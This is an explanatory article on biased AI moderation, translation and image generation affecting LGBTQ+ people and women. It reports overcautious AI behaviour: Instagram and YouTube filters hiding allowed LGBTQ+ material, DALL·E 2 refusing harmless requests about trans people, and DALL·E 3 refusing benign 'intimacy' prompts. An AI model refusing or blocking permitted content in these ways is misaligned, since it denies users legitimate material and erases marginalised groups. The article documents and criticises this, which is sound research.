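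Other evidence suggests that Perspective gives too much weight to swearing. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared its scores with people's ratings. Among the comments that Perspective rated as toxic and people did not, 82% were profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Among those that people rated as toxic and Perspective did not, the largest category was attacks on people's identity, at 39%.

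### Who decides whether a slur is friendly

One possible solution is to have members of the targeted group label the training examples. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with 300 posts that each contained an anti-gay slur, the n-word or "bitch". Members of the targeted group judged whether the writer had reclaimed the word and whether they would report the post as hate speech.

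The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for "bitch". Only 21 annotators took part, recruited through networks of AI researchers, so these numbers are rough. But if gay people themselves disagree about a post, software has no single correct label to learn.

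The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its writer belonged to the group and if the writer did not. For the anti-gay slur and the n-word, Perspective's scores were closer to their answers for writers outside the group. Perspective therefore tends to score a gay man joking with his friends as if he were a hostile stranger.

### Language models take over from Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company won't help customers move to a replacement.

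After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check whether it fixed the bias. Comparing results over time was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model and did not keep old versions available. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier check in which a newer version reclassified about 10,000 texts in one collection from toxic to harmless, and 232 from harmless to toxic. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study its final behaviour.

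Perspective's errors may also outlast it in other systems. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text from the data that trains language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this filtering leaves models with less harmless LGBTQ+ text to learn from, because Perspective flags such text too often. Researchers then often used Perspective to evaluate the finished models, and those evaluations could not show what the filtering had removed.

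Platforms are now turning to language models, which can judge a post against a policy written in ordinary language. In principle, they could handle reclaimed slurs much better, since a policy can explain how reclaimed uses differ from abusive ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this in November on the same 300 posts, using four general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation.

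No system reliably agreed with the annotators, and all of them did worst on language that Black people have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation did little better or worse than the others. Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and hateful uses to the instructions. The definitions couldn't affect some systems, because those systems don't take their policy from the prompt. In the others, the definitions changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

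This was a simulated task. The four general models date from 2024 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Three of the moderation systems gave only a general verdict or score, such as "unsafe". The researchers counted a flag as a judgment that the slur was hateful, although something else in the post could have triggered it. Because the annotators disagreed so much, even a perfect system could not have matched all of them.

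### YouTube's Restricted Mode

The tests so far measured scores. On YouTube and Instagram, the filters really did hide LGBTQ+ material from users.

YouTube's Restricted Mode is an optional setting that hides videos about sexual activity, drug use, war, crime and other "mature" subjects. In March 2017, LGBTQ+ creators complained that it was hiding videos with nothing sexual in them. YouTube admitted that the filter was not working as it should.

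In August 2019, a group of YouTube creators sued Google (Divino v. Google), including Sal Bardo, Stephanie Frosch, and the couple Bria Kam and Chrissy Chambers. Scene Magazine's *Court discontinues YouTube LGBTQ+ discrimination lawsuit* reports their claim that LGBTQ+ keywords caused YouTube's software to mistake their videos for adult content. They also complained that YouTube age-restricted some videos and blocked adverts on others, which would have cost them money.

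Judge Virginia DeMarchi rejected the claims. The creators argued that YouTube had violated their right to free speech, but the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies like YouTube (MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*). They also argued that YouTube had falsely advertised itself as neutral, but an appeals court had already ruled that YouTube's statements about moderation are not advertising, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

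The creators' last claim was that YouTube had broken a contract by treating them unequally. DeMarchi dismissed it permanently in July 2023 because public statements about neutrality don't create a contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, YouTube Win Dismissal of LGBTQ Creators Bias Suit* (2023). The creators also pointed to more specific language in YouTube's terms, but YouTube had apparently added it in 2021, two years after they sued, so YouTube could not have broken that promise in 2019 (Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* (2023)).

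The creators lost because none of the laws they relied on applied, even if everything they said about the software was true. The court therefore never examined whether the filter treated LGBTQ+ videos worse than others. The appeal ruling on advertising came from a case brought by Prager University, a conservative non-profit whose videos Restricted Mode had also hidden. Because the setting affected other contentious subjects too, a hidden LGBTQ+ video does not by itself prove that the filter singled out LGBTQ+ people.

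A stronger allegation came from a separate lawsuit about race, in which creators claimed that a Google employee had admitted in September 2017 that YouTube's algorithm discriminated against several groups, including LGBTQ+ users. MediaPost's *YouTube Prevails In Battle With Content Creators Who Alleged Discrimination* reports that YouTube also won that case, so the alleged admission remains unproven.

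### LGBTQ+ hashtags on Instagram

In January 2025, the newsletter User Mag reported in *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* that Instagram had hidden posts with LGBTQ+ hashtags from teenagers. The hashtags included #gay, #lesbian, #bisexual, #trans, #queer, #nonbinary and dozens more. Instagram's sensitive content filter, which is meant to hide sexually suggestive posts, hid them from anyone who had it on, and it is on by default for teenagers. A teenager who searched for one of these terms got a blank page with a link to the policy.

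Metro Weekly reported that material about straight couples stayed visible, even when it showed them in romantic situations. This comparison is an informal paired test, and it makes it hard to argue that the filter was simply restricting all romantic content.

Meta, which owns Instagram, lifted the restrictions after User Mag asked about them. A spokesperson said the company had "mistakenly restricted" the terms and that it does "not consider LGBTQ+ terms to be sensitive" (Latin Times). According to Beebom, Meta blamed technology that had misclassified the words. Meta didn't explain how that happened. A plausible cause is the one that affected Perspective, since words like "lesbian" are common in pornography and a classifier could learn to associate the two.

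The LGBTQ+ media group GLAAD replied that Meta should test important updates before launch, whether or not the error was intentional (Net Influencer). That seems fair, since a quick search for "#gay" from a teenager's account would have exposed the problem.

### Errors, policies and suspicions

YouTube and Meta have both admitted that their filters hid material their own rules allowed. These admissions establish that the errors happened, but they don't prove the companies' explanations of why.

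Some restrictions are deliberate policy, such as a platform's decision to hide suggestive pictures from teenagers or to leave discussions of sex out of Restricted Mode. If a platform's rules treat a video about coming out as "mature", the software that hides it is working as intended, and people who object have to get the rule changed rather than the software retrained. Policy changes can also allow more abuse of minorities to stay up, as happened when Meta relaxed its rules against dehumanising language in early 2025.

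Many LGBTQ+ creators also believe that platforms secretly show their posts to fewer people, a practice known as shadow banning. This is much harder to prove, because a post can also lose viewers when its topic goes out of fashion or the platform changes its ranking for everyone, and the creator can't see the cause. The Instagram case makes the suspicion more reasonable, because a real restriction lasted for months while users who tried to draw attention to it got little notice.

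Errors of this kind also affect other groups. My Mobile India's *Instagram Blocks Political Hashtags Including #democrats Citing “Sensitive Content”* describes a later block that Meta also called an error, and says that in 2020 Instagram stopped users from sharing posts with #blacklivesmatter and blamed its spam detection. These cases could mean that crude filters often fail on contentious subjects, or that "error" has become a convenient excuse. Outsiders could learn more by posting the same picture from many similar accounts, with and without "#lesbian", and comparing how many people see each version.

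### Photographs of women

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell image classifiers that rate how sexual a photograph is, and platforms can use these ratings to decide which pictures to hide or show to fewer people. Journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested the three companies' classifiers for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), using hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or undergoing medical examinations. The software rated women as more sexually suggestive than men in comparable pictures, especially if the photograph showed nipples, a pregnant belly or exercise.

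The journalists also tried photographs from the US National Cancer Institute that show how to examine a breast for signs of cancer. According to Al Bawaba, Google's software gave one of them the highest possible score for "raciness", Microsoft's rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Amazon's label is arguably correct, since the picture presumably shows a bare breast, but Microsoft's is wrong. A platform that relied on Microsoft's rating could hide information that helps women detect cancer early.

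Mauro then photographed himself shirtless in long trousers. Microsoft's software gave the picture a raciness score of 22%, which rose to 97% when he put on a bra, according to GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype*. The bra covered more of his body, so the software can't have been measuring bare skin.

The same man appeared in both pictures, so the jump doesn't directly measure how the software treats women. The score probably rose because training photographs that showed bras were often sexual, just as comments that contained "gay" were often abusive. If so, the bra works as a proxy for gender, and a woman photographed in a sports bra at the gym would get a high score while a bare-chested man beside her would not.

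The journalists chose the photographs themselves, so their tests show that the bias exists but not how large it is for ordinary pictures. They also tested products that any developer can buy, while a platform may use different software, set its own cut-off or combine the score with other information. The Guardian's claim that such software may have suppressed countless photographs of women is plausible, but the scores don't prove it.

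The bias can also distort research that uses these classifiers. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found that searches for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" returned racier pictures than searches for "American women". DW measured how racy the pictures were with Google's own image software. If that software rates some women as racier than others in similar pictures, part of the difference could come from the software itself.

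### What a looser filter lets through

Raising the cut-off so that the software flags less is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it can expose gay people to more abuse, because that abuse also contains the word "gay".

Suppose the newspaper in the earlier example raises the cut-off for comments with "gay" until the software flags only 6 of the 200 harmless ones. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 3%, the same as for other comments. But the software now misses 40 of the 100 abusive comments instead of 5. The newspaper publishes 54 more harmless comments and 35 more abusive ones, many of them aimed at its gay readers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to read abuse than to have a comment deleted, and gay readers may well disagree about this.

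After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, the average number of posts with transphobic slurs in one study's sample rose from 115 to 418 a week, and homophobic posts rose from 1,310 to 1,737 (*X under Musk's leadership*). Many things changed at the company at once, so the study can't show that looser moderation caused the increases.

The homophobic posts are also hard to interpret. Many consisted only of a username and a slur, and some of these could have been friends teasing each other. Perspective rated them as toxic, but a second classifier did not count them as hate speech. When the researchers used the second classifier and left out reposts, the increase in homophobic posts was no longer statistically significant. The increase in transphobic posts was much larger.

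Better software can avoid part of the trade-off. Retraining made Dixon and colleagues' model better at telling harmless from abusive sentences about the same group, so it could flag fewer harmless comments without missing more abuse. Retraining works less well for reclaimed slurs, where the words can be identical and only the speaker and the audience differ.

Hartmann and colleagues want future moderation tools to take into account who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what was said before. They acknowledge that this would mean holding more personal data about people who are already at risk. To recognise a gay man's joke as a joke, a platform might need to know that he is gay, which he may not have told his family.

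## Machine translation that guesses a person's gender

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" means that somebody is a doctor. Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she", so the sentence doesn't reveal whether the doctor is a man or a woman. English normally needs one or the other, and a translation program that returns a single answer has to choose. For years Google Translate chose "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. (Image generators have the same gap to fill when someone asks for a picture of a doctor.)

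Kuczmarski (2018) explained in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the software learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations on the web and copied their biases. A program that always picks the most likely translation can also exaggerate those biases. Suppose 70 of every 100 training sentences about doctors use "he". "He" is then the better guess for any single sentence, so the program uses it every time.

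### Did Google Translate copy the job market or exaggerate it?

*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) tested Google Translate on 1,019 job titles from US employment statistics. The researchers put each title into a sentence like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages where the sentence doesn't specify the person's gender, including Turkish, Hungarian, Japanese and Swahili. When Google Translate turned these sentences into English, it used "he" in 58.9% of cases, "she" in 11.8% and a neutral pronoun in 15.9%. In the rest, the researchers couldn't identify a pronoun.

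The table compares some of the results with the share of women who actually do these jobs in the United States.

| Type of job | Women in the job | "She" | "He" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education and libraries | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 25.5% | 4.2% | 66.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 61.9% |
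| Average of all job titles | 35.9% | 11.8% | 58.9% |

Even among sentences with "he" or "she", women's share is about 17%, less than half their share of the jobs. So the software exaggerated the imbalance overall. In healthcare support, it wrote "he" more often than "she", although seven in eight workers are women. In construction, however, "she" was more common than women are among the workers.

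Prates and colleagues report no correlation between the pronouns the software used for jobs and the actual share of women in them. This seems to conflict with their own figures by type of job, in which "she" is clearly more common in fields where women predominate. The software seems to have had a general bias toward "he" while still partly reflecting which jobs women do. The bias also varied by language, with "she" appearing in 34% of translations from Hungarian but under 3% of those from Turkish.

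In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) compared Google's English translations of Hungarian sentences with job statistics from the countries of both languages, and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians think of as male or female. These benchmarks suit Hungarian better than American job statistics suit Turkish or Swahili. They found errors against both sexes, but far more often against women. The translations were closer to people's perceptions than to the statistics, which makes sense for software that learns from what people write.

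Even if the software matched the statistics, it would often be wrong about individuals. If 60% of doctors were men and a program wrote "he" for a random 60% of doctors, it would get the pronoun wrong for nearly half of them. Google later adopted a stricter standard, under which a translation is biased if it specifies a gender that the original sentence doesn't.

### When the sentence gives the answer

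In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. A Spanish translation should therefore use the feminine "la doctora", but a program that follows the stereotype that doctors are men writes "el doctor".

This is a clearer error than guessing, because the source sentence indicates the person's gender and the translation contradicts it. "O bir doktor" doesn't indicate gender, so people can reasonably disagree about what the program should do with it. Here, anyone who can read the source sentence can see the mistake without job statistics, but someone who reads only the Spanish has no reason to suspect one.

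Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer collected 3,888 such sentences for *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019), split almost equally between men and women and between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. People agree about 95% of the time on who the pronoun refers to. The researchers translated the sentences into up to eight languages with services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SYSTRAN.

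Google got the gender right in 64% of the French translations, 53% of the Spanish and 38% of the Russian. The best result for any service was Microsoft's 74% in German, and many results were no better than chance. Every service did better on sentences that fitted a stereotype, such as those with a female nurse, than on sentences that didn't. On a 100-point score that counts both missed and wrong labels, Google scored 21 points higher on the stereotypical sentences in Spanish and 38 points higher in Hebrew.

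The researchers then added "pretty" before each woman's job and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. In one sentence, about a baker who "always messes up the kitchen", Google used the feminine word for baker only after "pretty" was added, even though the original sentence included the pronoun "she". Slator, a trade publication, quotes the researcher Eva Vanmassenhove on a similar case: "I am a surgeon" became masculine in Spanish, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" became feminine.

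These sentences are artificial, and the automatic scoring agreed with native speakers only 87% of the time. Some Spanish job titles, such as "sastre" (tailor), have no feminine form. But these limitations can't explain why a single adjective changed so many translations.

### The 2018 remedy: two translations instead of one

Prates and colleagues published their results online in September 2018, and newspapers reported them. On 6 December Google announced that it would show both a feminine and a masculine translation in some cases. Google cited no study, so it is unknown whether the paper influenced the change.

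Google Translate's gender-specific translations covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and whole sentences from Turkish into English. For single words, Google only had to add genders to its dictionary. Sentences were harder, and *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes three steps for handling them.

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish sentence leaves someone's gender open. A list of pronouns wouldn't be enough, because "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun but can mean either "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples that people had rated.
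2. If the gender is open, the translation model produces a feminine version, a masculine version and an ordinary one. A marker at the start of the sentence specifies which gender to use. The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.
3. A filter compares the feminine and masculine versions. If they differ in anything except gender, the user sees only the ordinary translation.

The third step discarded many good pairs. The model wrote the two versions separately, so one might contain "really" and the other "actually", and the filter then rejected both. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries did not specify gender, and that the feature gave two translations for around 60% of those. The rest still got a single guess.

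### The 2020 remedy: rewriting the first translation

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a method that avoids this problem. The software first translates the sentence as usual. If the original is gender-neutral but the translation uses "he" or "she", a second program rewrites the English sentence with the other gender. A final check confirms that nothing else has changed, which rarely happens because the second version is an edit of the first. With this method, Google also no longer needed a separate classifier for every source language.

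Google trained the rewriter on millions of sentence pairs, which it made by swapping the pronouns in ordinary English sentences. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car", so Google used a language model to pick the version that read more naturally.

The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time, and when the software showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google measured the improvement with this formula:

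bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

The rate is how often the software chooses a gender that the original doesn't specify, and the reduction is measured relative to the old software's rate. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the 2018 method to 95% with the 2020 method. If the old software guessed in 100 Turkish sentences, the 2018 method would still guess in about 40 and the 2020 method in about 5. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, the reduction was at least 90%.

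These are Google's own figures, and they cover only the languages and kinds of sentence the feature handles. In June 2026, Google still warned on its help page that the two-version feature doesn't work with all Translate options. An older version of the page, *Get gendered translations*, says the feature supports fewer languages for whole sentences than for single words.

Both methods also keep the software's own guess and add an alternative beside it. This works well for "o bir doktor", but it doesn't help with the sentence about the doctor who asked the nurse to help her, because the software has to identify the one correct version.

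### Translation in 2025 and 2026

In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns. Where a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun, every system they tested used masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, used masculine pronouns four to six times as often.

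Google's 2020 remedy already covered three of the six languages: Turkish, Finnish and Persian. The test sentences mention two people, one of each sex, so they may have been too complicated for the two-version feature.

The systems almost never stayed neutral when the sentence left the gender open, but the neutral wording the test required was "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy", which few English speakers would write. When the context showed who was meant, GPT-4 chose the right pronoun 89% of the time and Google Translate 55%. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model on their own examples. It got 88% of the whole test right, compared with 35% for GPT-4, but the training made its ordinary translations slightly worse.

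Newer systems also favour masculine forms when translating from Basque into Spanish and French. Basque has no grammatical gender, while Spanish and French usually mark it on job titles. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested 15 systems on 1,827 sentences and found this preference in all of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek and Google Translate.

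Housekeepers were the most extreme case. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country's employment data, yet masculine forms were about 25 times as common as the share of men in the job would suggest. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently translated as feminine. GPT-5's translations matched the real gender balance of jobs most closely, but only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.49 in Spanish (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.

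Spanish and French traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, which partly defends these translations, since "el doctor" doesn't necessarily mean the doctor is a man. But that convention doesn't explain why nurses were translated as feminine and housekeepers weren't.

The defence fails when the original specifies the gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier rearrangement of the 2019 test. It contains 1,582 pairs of English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and a model gets credit only if it translates both sentences in a pair correctly. A model that always uses the masculine scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

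The table shows the results for Gemma 2, a general model from Google, and TowerPlus, a version of Gemma 2 that other developers trained further for translation. The last two rows show how often each model used the masculine rather than the feminine after the researchers replaced "he" or "she" with a neutral form such as "they".

| | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences right, Gemma 2 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
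| Both sentences right, TowerPlus | 64% | 87% | 71% | 80% |
| Masculine without "he" or "she", Gemma 2 | 86% | 87% | 84% | 86% |
| Masculine without "he" or "she", TowerPlus | 89% | 93% | 91% | 89% |

Training for translation made the model far better at following the pronoun, but it didn't weaken the preference for the masculine. An experiment on the models' attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, suggests why. The researchers switched off up to 20 of the heads that linked the job title most strongly to "he" or "she". The models then produced far fewer correct feminine forms, while correct masculine forms hardly changed. The models seem to default to the masculine unless something in the sentence signals otherwise.

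A chatbot that millions of people use can still follow a gender stereotype when the pronoun contradicts it. On 26 July 2026, ChatGPT translated a sentence about a housekeeper into Italian twice, once with "he" and once with "she", and wrote the feminine "la governante" both times. This is a single example and a hard one, since the masculine "il governante" normally means a ruler and a good translator would have chosen another word.

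These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well follow pronouns better. The TowerPlus results are a reason not to assume that those models' default gender choices have improved as much.

### Singular "they" and neutral wording

A translator may want to avoid gendered wording for two reasons. If a speech mentions "pensioners", the aim is to include everyone, and neutral wording is enough. In Italian, "le persone pensionate" ("retired people") can replace the masculine "i pensionati". If a non-binary person uses "they", the translation may need a form that shows the person is non-binary.

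*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested the first task on sentences from the European Parliament, in Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Five freely available models had to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it to match. They labelled most sentences correctly. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", they often wrote a gendered translation, in many cases more than half the time. Detailed instructions helped, especially with the larger models. A user who types in a sentence without such instructions is likely to get a masculine translation.

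*Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, reports that ChatGPT left out feminine and neutral translations even when explicitly asked to include them.

Results for the second task are worse. French has no established equivalent of singular "they", though some people use "iel", a blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she). In *FairTranslate* (2025), four freely available models tended to translate singular "they" as a plural. When the prompt explained the grammar, the models used the singular in short sentences, but chose "il" or "elle". They produced "iel" more often only when the prompt combined this explanation with a moral reason to be inclusive.

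*What about “em”?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial translation services also have trouble with newer English pronouns. Google said in 2018 that it planned to address non-binary gender in translation, but in June 2026 its help page still described saving only "both feminine and masculine results".

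## Image generators: stereotypes and an over-correction

The prompt "a doctor", like the Turkish "o bir doktor", doesn't specify a gender, but an image generator has to show a particular person. The first widely used generators, including Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, became available in 2022, and other companies soon built them into their own products. By mid-2023, users of the design website Canva had made 114 million images with Stable Diffusion, according to *Generative AI Takes Stereotypes and Bias From Bad to Worse*, a reposted Bloomberg article. Most of the evidence of bias in these deployed systems comes from pictures that researchers and journalists generated as a test.

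### From a prompt to a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, the model adds random noise to captioned pictures, a little at a time, and learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, it converts the user's description, called the prompt, into a list of numbers. It then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the numbers to steer the result towards training pictures with similar captions. The starting noise is different each time, so the same prompt can produce different pictures.

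Bias can enter before the software draws anything. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images gathered automatically from the web. If people caption a photograph of a man "doctor" and one of a woman "female doctor", the software will associate the plain word with men. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine wordings of the same prompts in three versions of the model, and traced the gender bias to the step that converts the prompt into numbers.

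Developers also use software to filter the training pictures, removing sexual images and selecting those that score well for beauty. Beauty is a matter of taste, and the scoring software has its own biases. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports OpenAI's finding that filtering explicit pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data made the model's bias worse. A likely reason is that such filters remove more pictures of women, since commercial image classifiers rate women as racier than men in comparable photographs. For example, if a collection had 1,000 pictures of each sex and the filter removed 300 pictures of women and 100 of men, women would make up 44% of what was left (700 of 1,600).

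Some services change users' prompts without telling them. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for making the people in DALL·E 2's pictures more diverse, and many outsiders guessed that it worked by adding words to prompts. Tests of such a service measure the combined effect of the model and the hidden changes.

### Stable Diffusion's judges and doctors

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 5,100 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words connected with crime, such as "inmate". Reporters judged by eye whether each picture showed a man or a woman. About 3% of the generated judges were women, compared with 34% of real American judges. For doctors, the figures were 7% and 39%, according to *Stable Biases*, a summary of the investigation.

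Women were over-represented in the low-paid jobs. Most pictures of fast-food workers and social workers showed women with darker skin. Among the well-paid jobs, only "judge" had more than one picture of a woman with the darkest skin type. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, replied that all models have the biases of their training data, and that publishing its models helps others measure and reduce those biases.

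Bloomberg compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with the American workforce, not with the model's training data, LAION-5B, so its investigation doesn't prove that the model amplifies the bias in that data, though people often cite it as proof. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) explains that the bias in LAION-5B is hard to estimate because its captions differ from the prompts people type. A comparison by Srinivasan (2024) comes closer to showing whether generators amplify bias. Pictures from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 were more skewed than both Google's image results for the same occupations and the labour statistics. This suggests that the generators added to the bias already on the web, although Google's ranking isn't a neutral sample of the web.

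### A larger test of 146 occupations

Luccioni and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion on 146 occupations from US labour statistics. For "laboratory technician", for example, they made 210 pictures with each system. To avoid assigning a gender to people who don't exist, they made 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and used software to sort these into 24 groups by similarity. They then checked which group each job picture most resembled.

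The table divides the occupations into fifths by the actual share of workers who are women. The last three columns give the share of images in groups where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Occupations | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
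| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the most male and most female jobs but showed too few women in the jobs between those extremes. DALL·E 2 was by far the worst, months after OpenAI had announced its diversity technique. In jobs where nearly half the workers are women, only 6% of DALL·E 2's pictures resembled the reference pictures of women.

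A second method, which used software to caption the pictures, gave similar results. Among the captions that mentioned gender, women's share was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2, compared with 47% in the real workforce. The captioning software has biases too, but they are unlikely to have produced the same ranking of the models as the first method by coincidence.

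Stable Diffusion 2 was more skewed than the version it replaced. Its developers had removed sexual material from the training data, according to CCStartup, so this may be another case of a filter removing images of women. They had also changed the software that converts prompts into numbers, which could be the cause instead.

### Lensa's portraits of women

In November 2022 the photo app Lensa added a feature that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into fantasy portraits. *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022) reported that more than 17 million people downloaded the app in the following weeks. Users uploaded 10 or more photographs, chose "male", "female" or "other", and paid a few dollars for 100 pictures.

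A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022), an Asian woman, got 100 portraits of herself, of which 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexual poses. Portraits of some colleagues showed them as astronauts and warriors. Sarah White, a technology executive, told O'Brien that she bought 350 pictures to find out why hers were so sexual. Some were topless, although she was clothed in every photograph she had uploaded.

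Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, blamed Stable Diffusion's training data, which it called "unfiltered internet content". Its chief executive said neither Prisma nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". The company also said it saw occasional sexualisation in all gender categories, "although in different ways", according to Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits*.

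The training data is probably a large part of the explanation, but Prisma's own choices seem to have mattered too. When the MIT Technology Review reporter told the app she was male, it showed her clothed, assertive and easier to recognise. She thought Lensa probably used different prompts for men. If so, part of the difference came from prompts that Prisma had written and could have changed.

These individual experiences don't show how often the problem occurred. Prisma said it was working to prevent nude pictures, and in a retest that CCStartup reposted, the app didn't sexualise a woman's portraits. Some users liked the exaggeration. The artist Jake Elwes told O'Brien that it was causing "trans euphoria", because the app made trans men look more masculine and trans women more feminine.

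### Pictures of transgender and non-binary people

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, tested how image generators respond to prompts that name a gender identity. They put terms such as "transgender woman", "non-binary person" and plain "woman" into ten sentences, for instance "person at a corporate event", and ran the prompts through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six people then described 984 of the resulting pictures.

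Real or implied nudity appeared in 12% of the pictures for trans terms, significantly more than for terms like "woman" and "man". The figure was 14% for "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use for an identity outside the usual two genders. The generators tended to draw two-spirit people as cartoons in an imitation of traditional dress, often in pairs, apparently because of the word "two". More than a quarter of the pictures for non-binary terms contained text or symbols, and 18% of those for "queer" contained a flag. The generators often gave trans women features usually considered masculine.

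"Cisgender" also produced more nudity than might be expected, at 8%. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the fragment "gender" may trigger it. That would make sense if web pages that use these words are more often pornographic than pages that just use "woman". As with Perspective and "gay", the software may have learned to associate a word with the kind of page it appears on.

Safety filters sometimes made matters worse by hiding harmless pictures of transgender people without reliably stopping pornographic ones. Stable Diffusion returned a black square for some pictures of a "transgender man at a corporate event", yet let through others with graphic images of genitals. DALL·E 2 refused several requests for a smiling trans person stroking a dog on a couch, but allowed the same sentence with "man" or "woman". It also refused "cisgender", so the wording itself, including "stroking", seems to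 have triggered the refusals.

The models were typical of late 2022, and 984 pictures is a small sample when divided among so many identities. But a later model still had a similar filter problem. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes work with queer artists, one of whom asked DALL·E 3 for "intimacy" 24 times. The moderation system refused five times. The artist laid the other pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, which was visible only through the gaps left by the refusals. Since the prompt mentioned neither sex nor sexuality, the refusals show an over-cautious filter rather than one that treats gay people differently.

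Ungless and colleagues also surveyed transgender and non-binary people who knew something about AI. Most rejected simple rules for blocking offensive pictures. They wanted developers to involve the people shown, choose training data more carefully and let users customise the results.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, and tried to avoid the narrow results of earlier generators. It had to switch the feature off within three weeks. Users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got a racially diverse group, and Gemini depicted some of the US Founding Fathers as non-white (MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024)). Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also mentions Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people.

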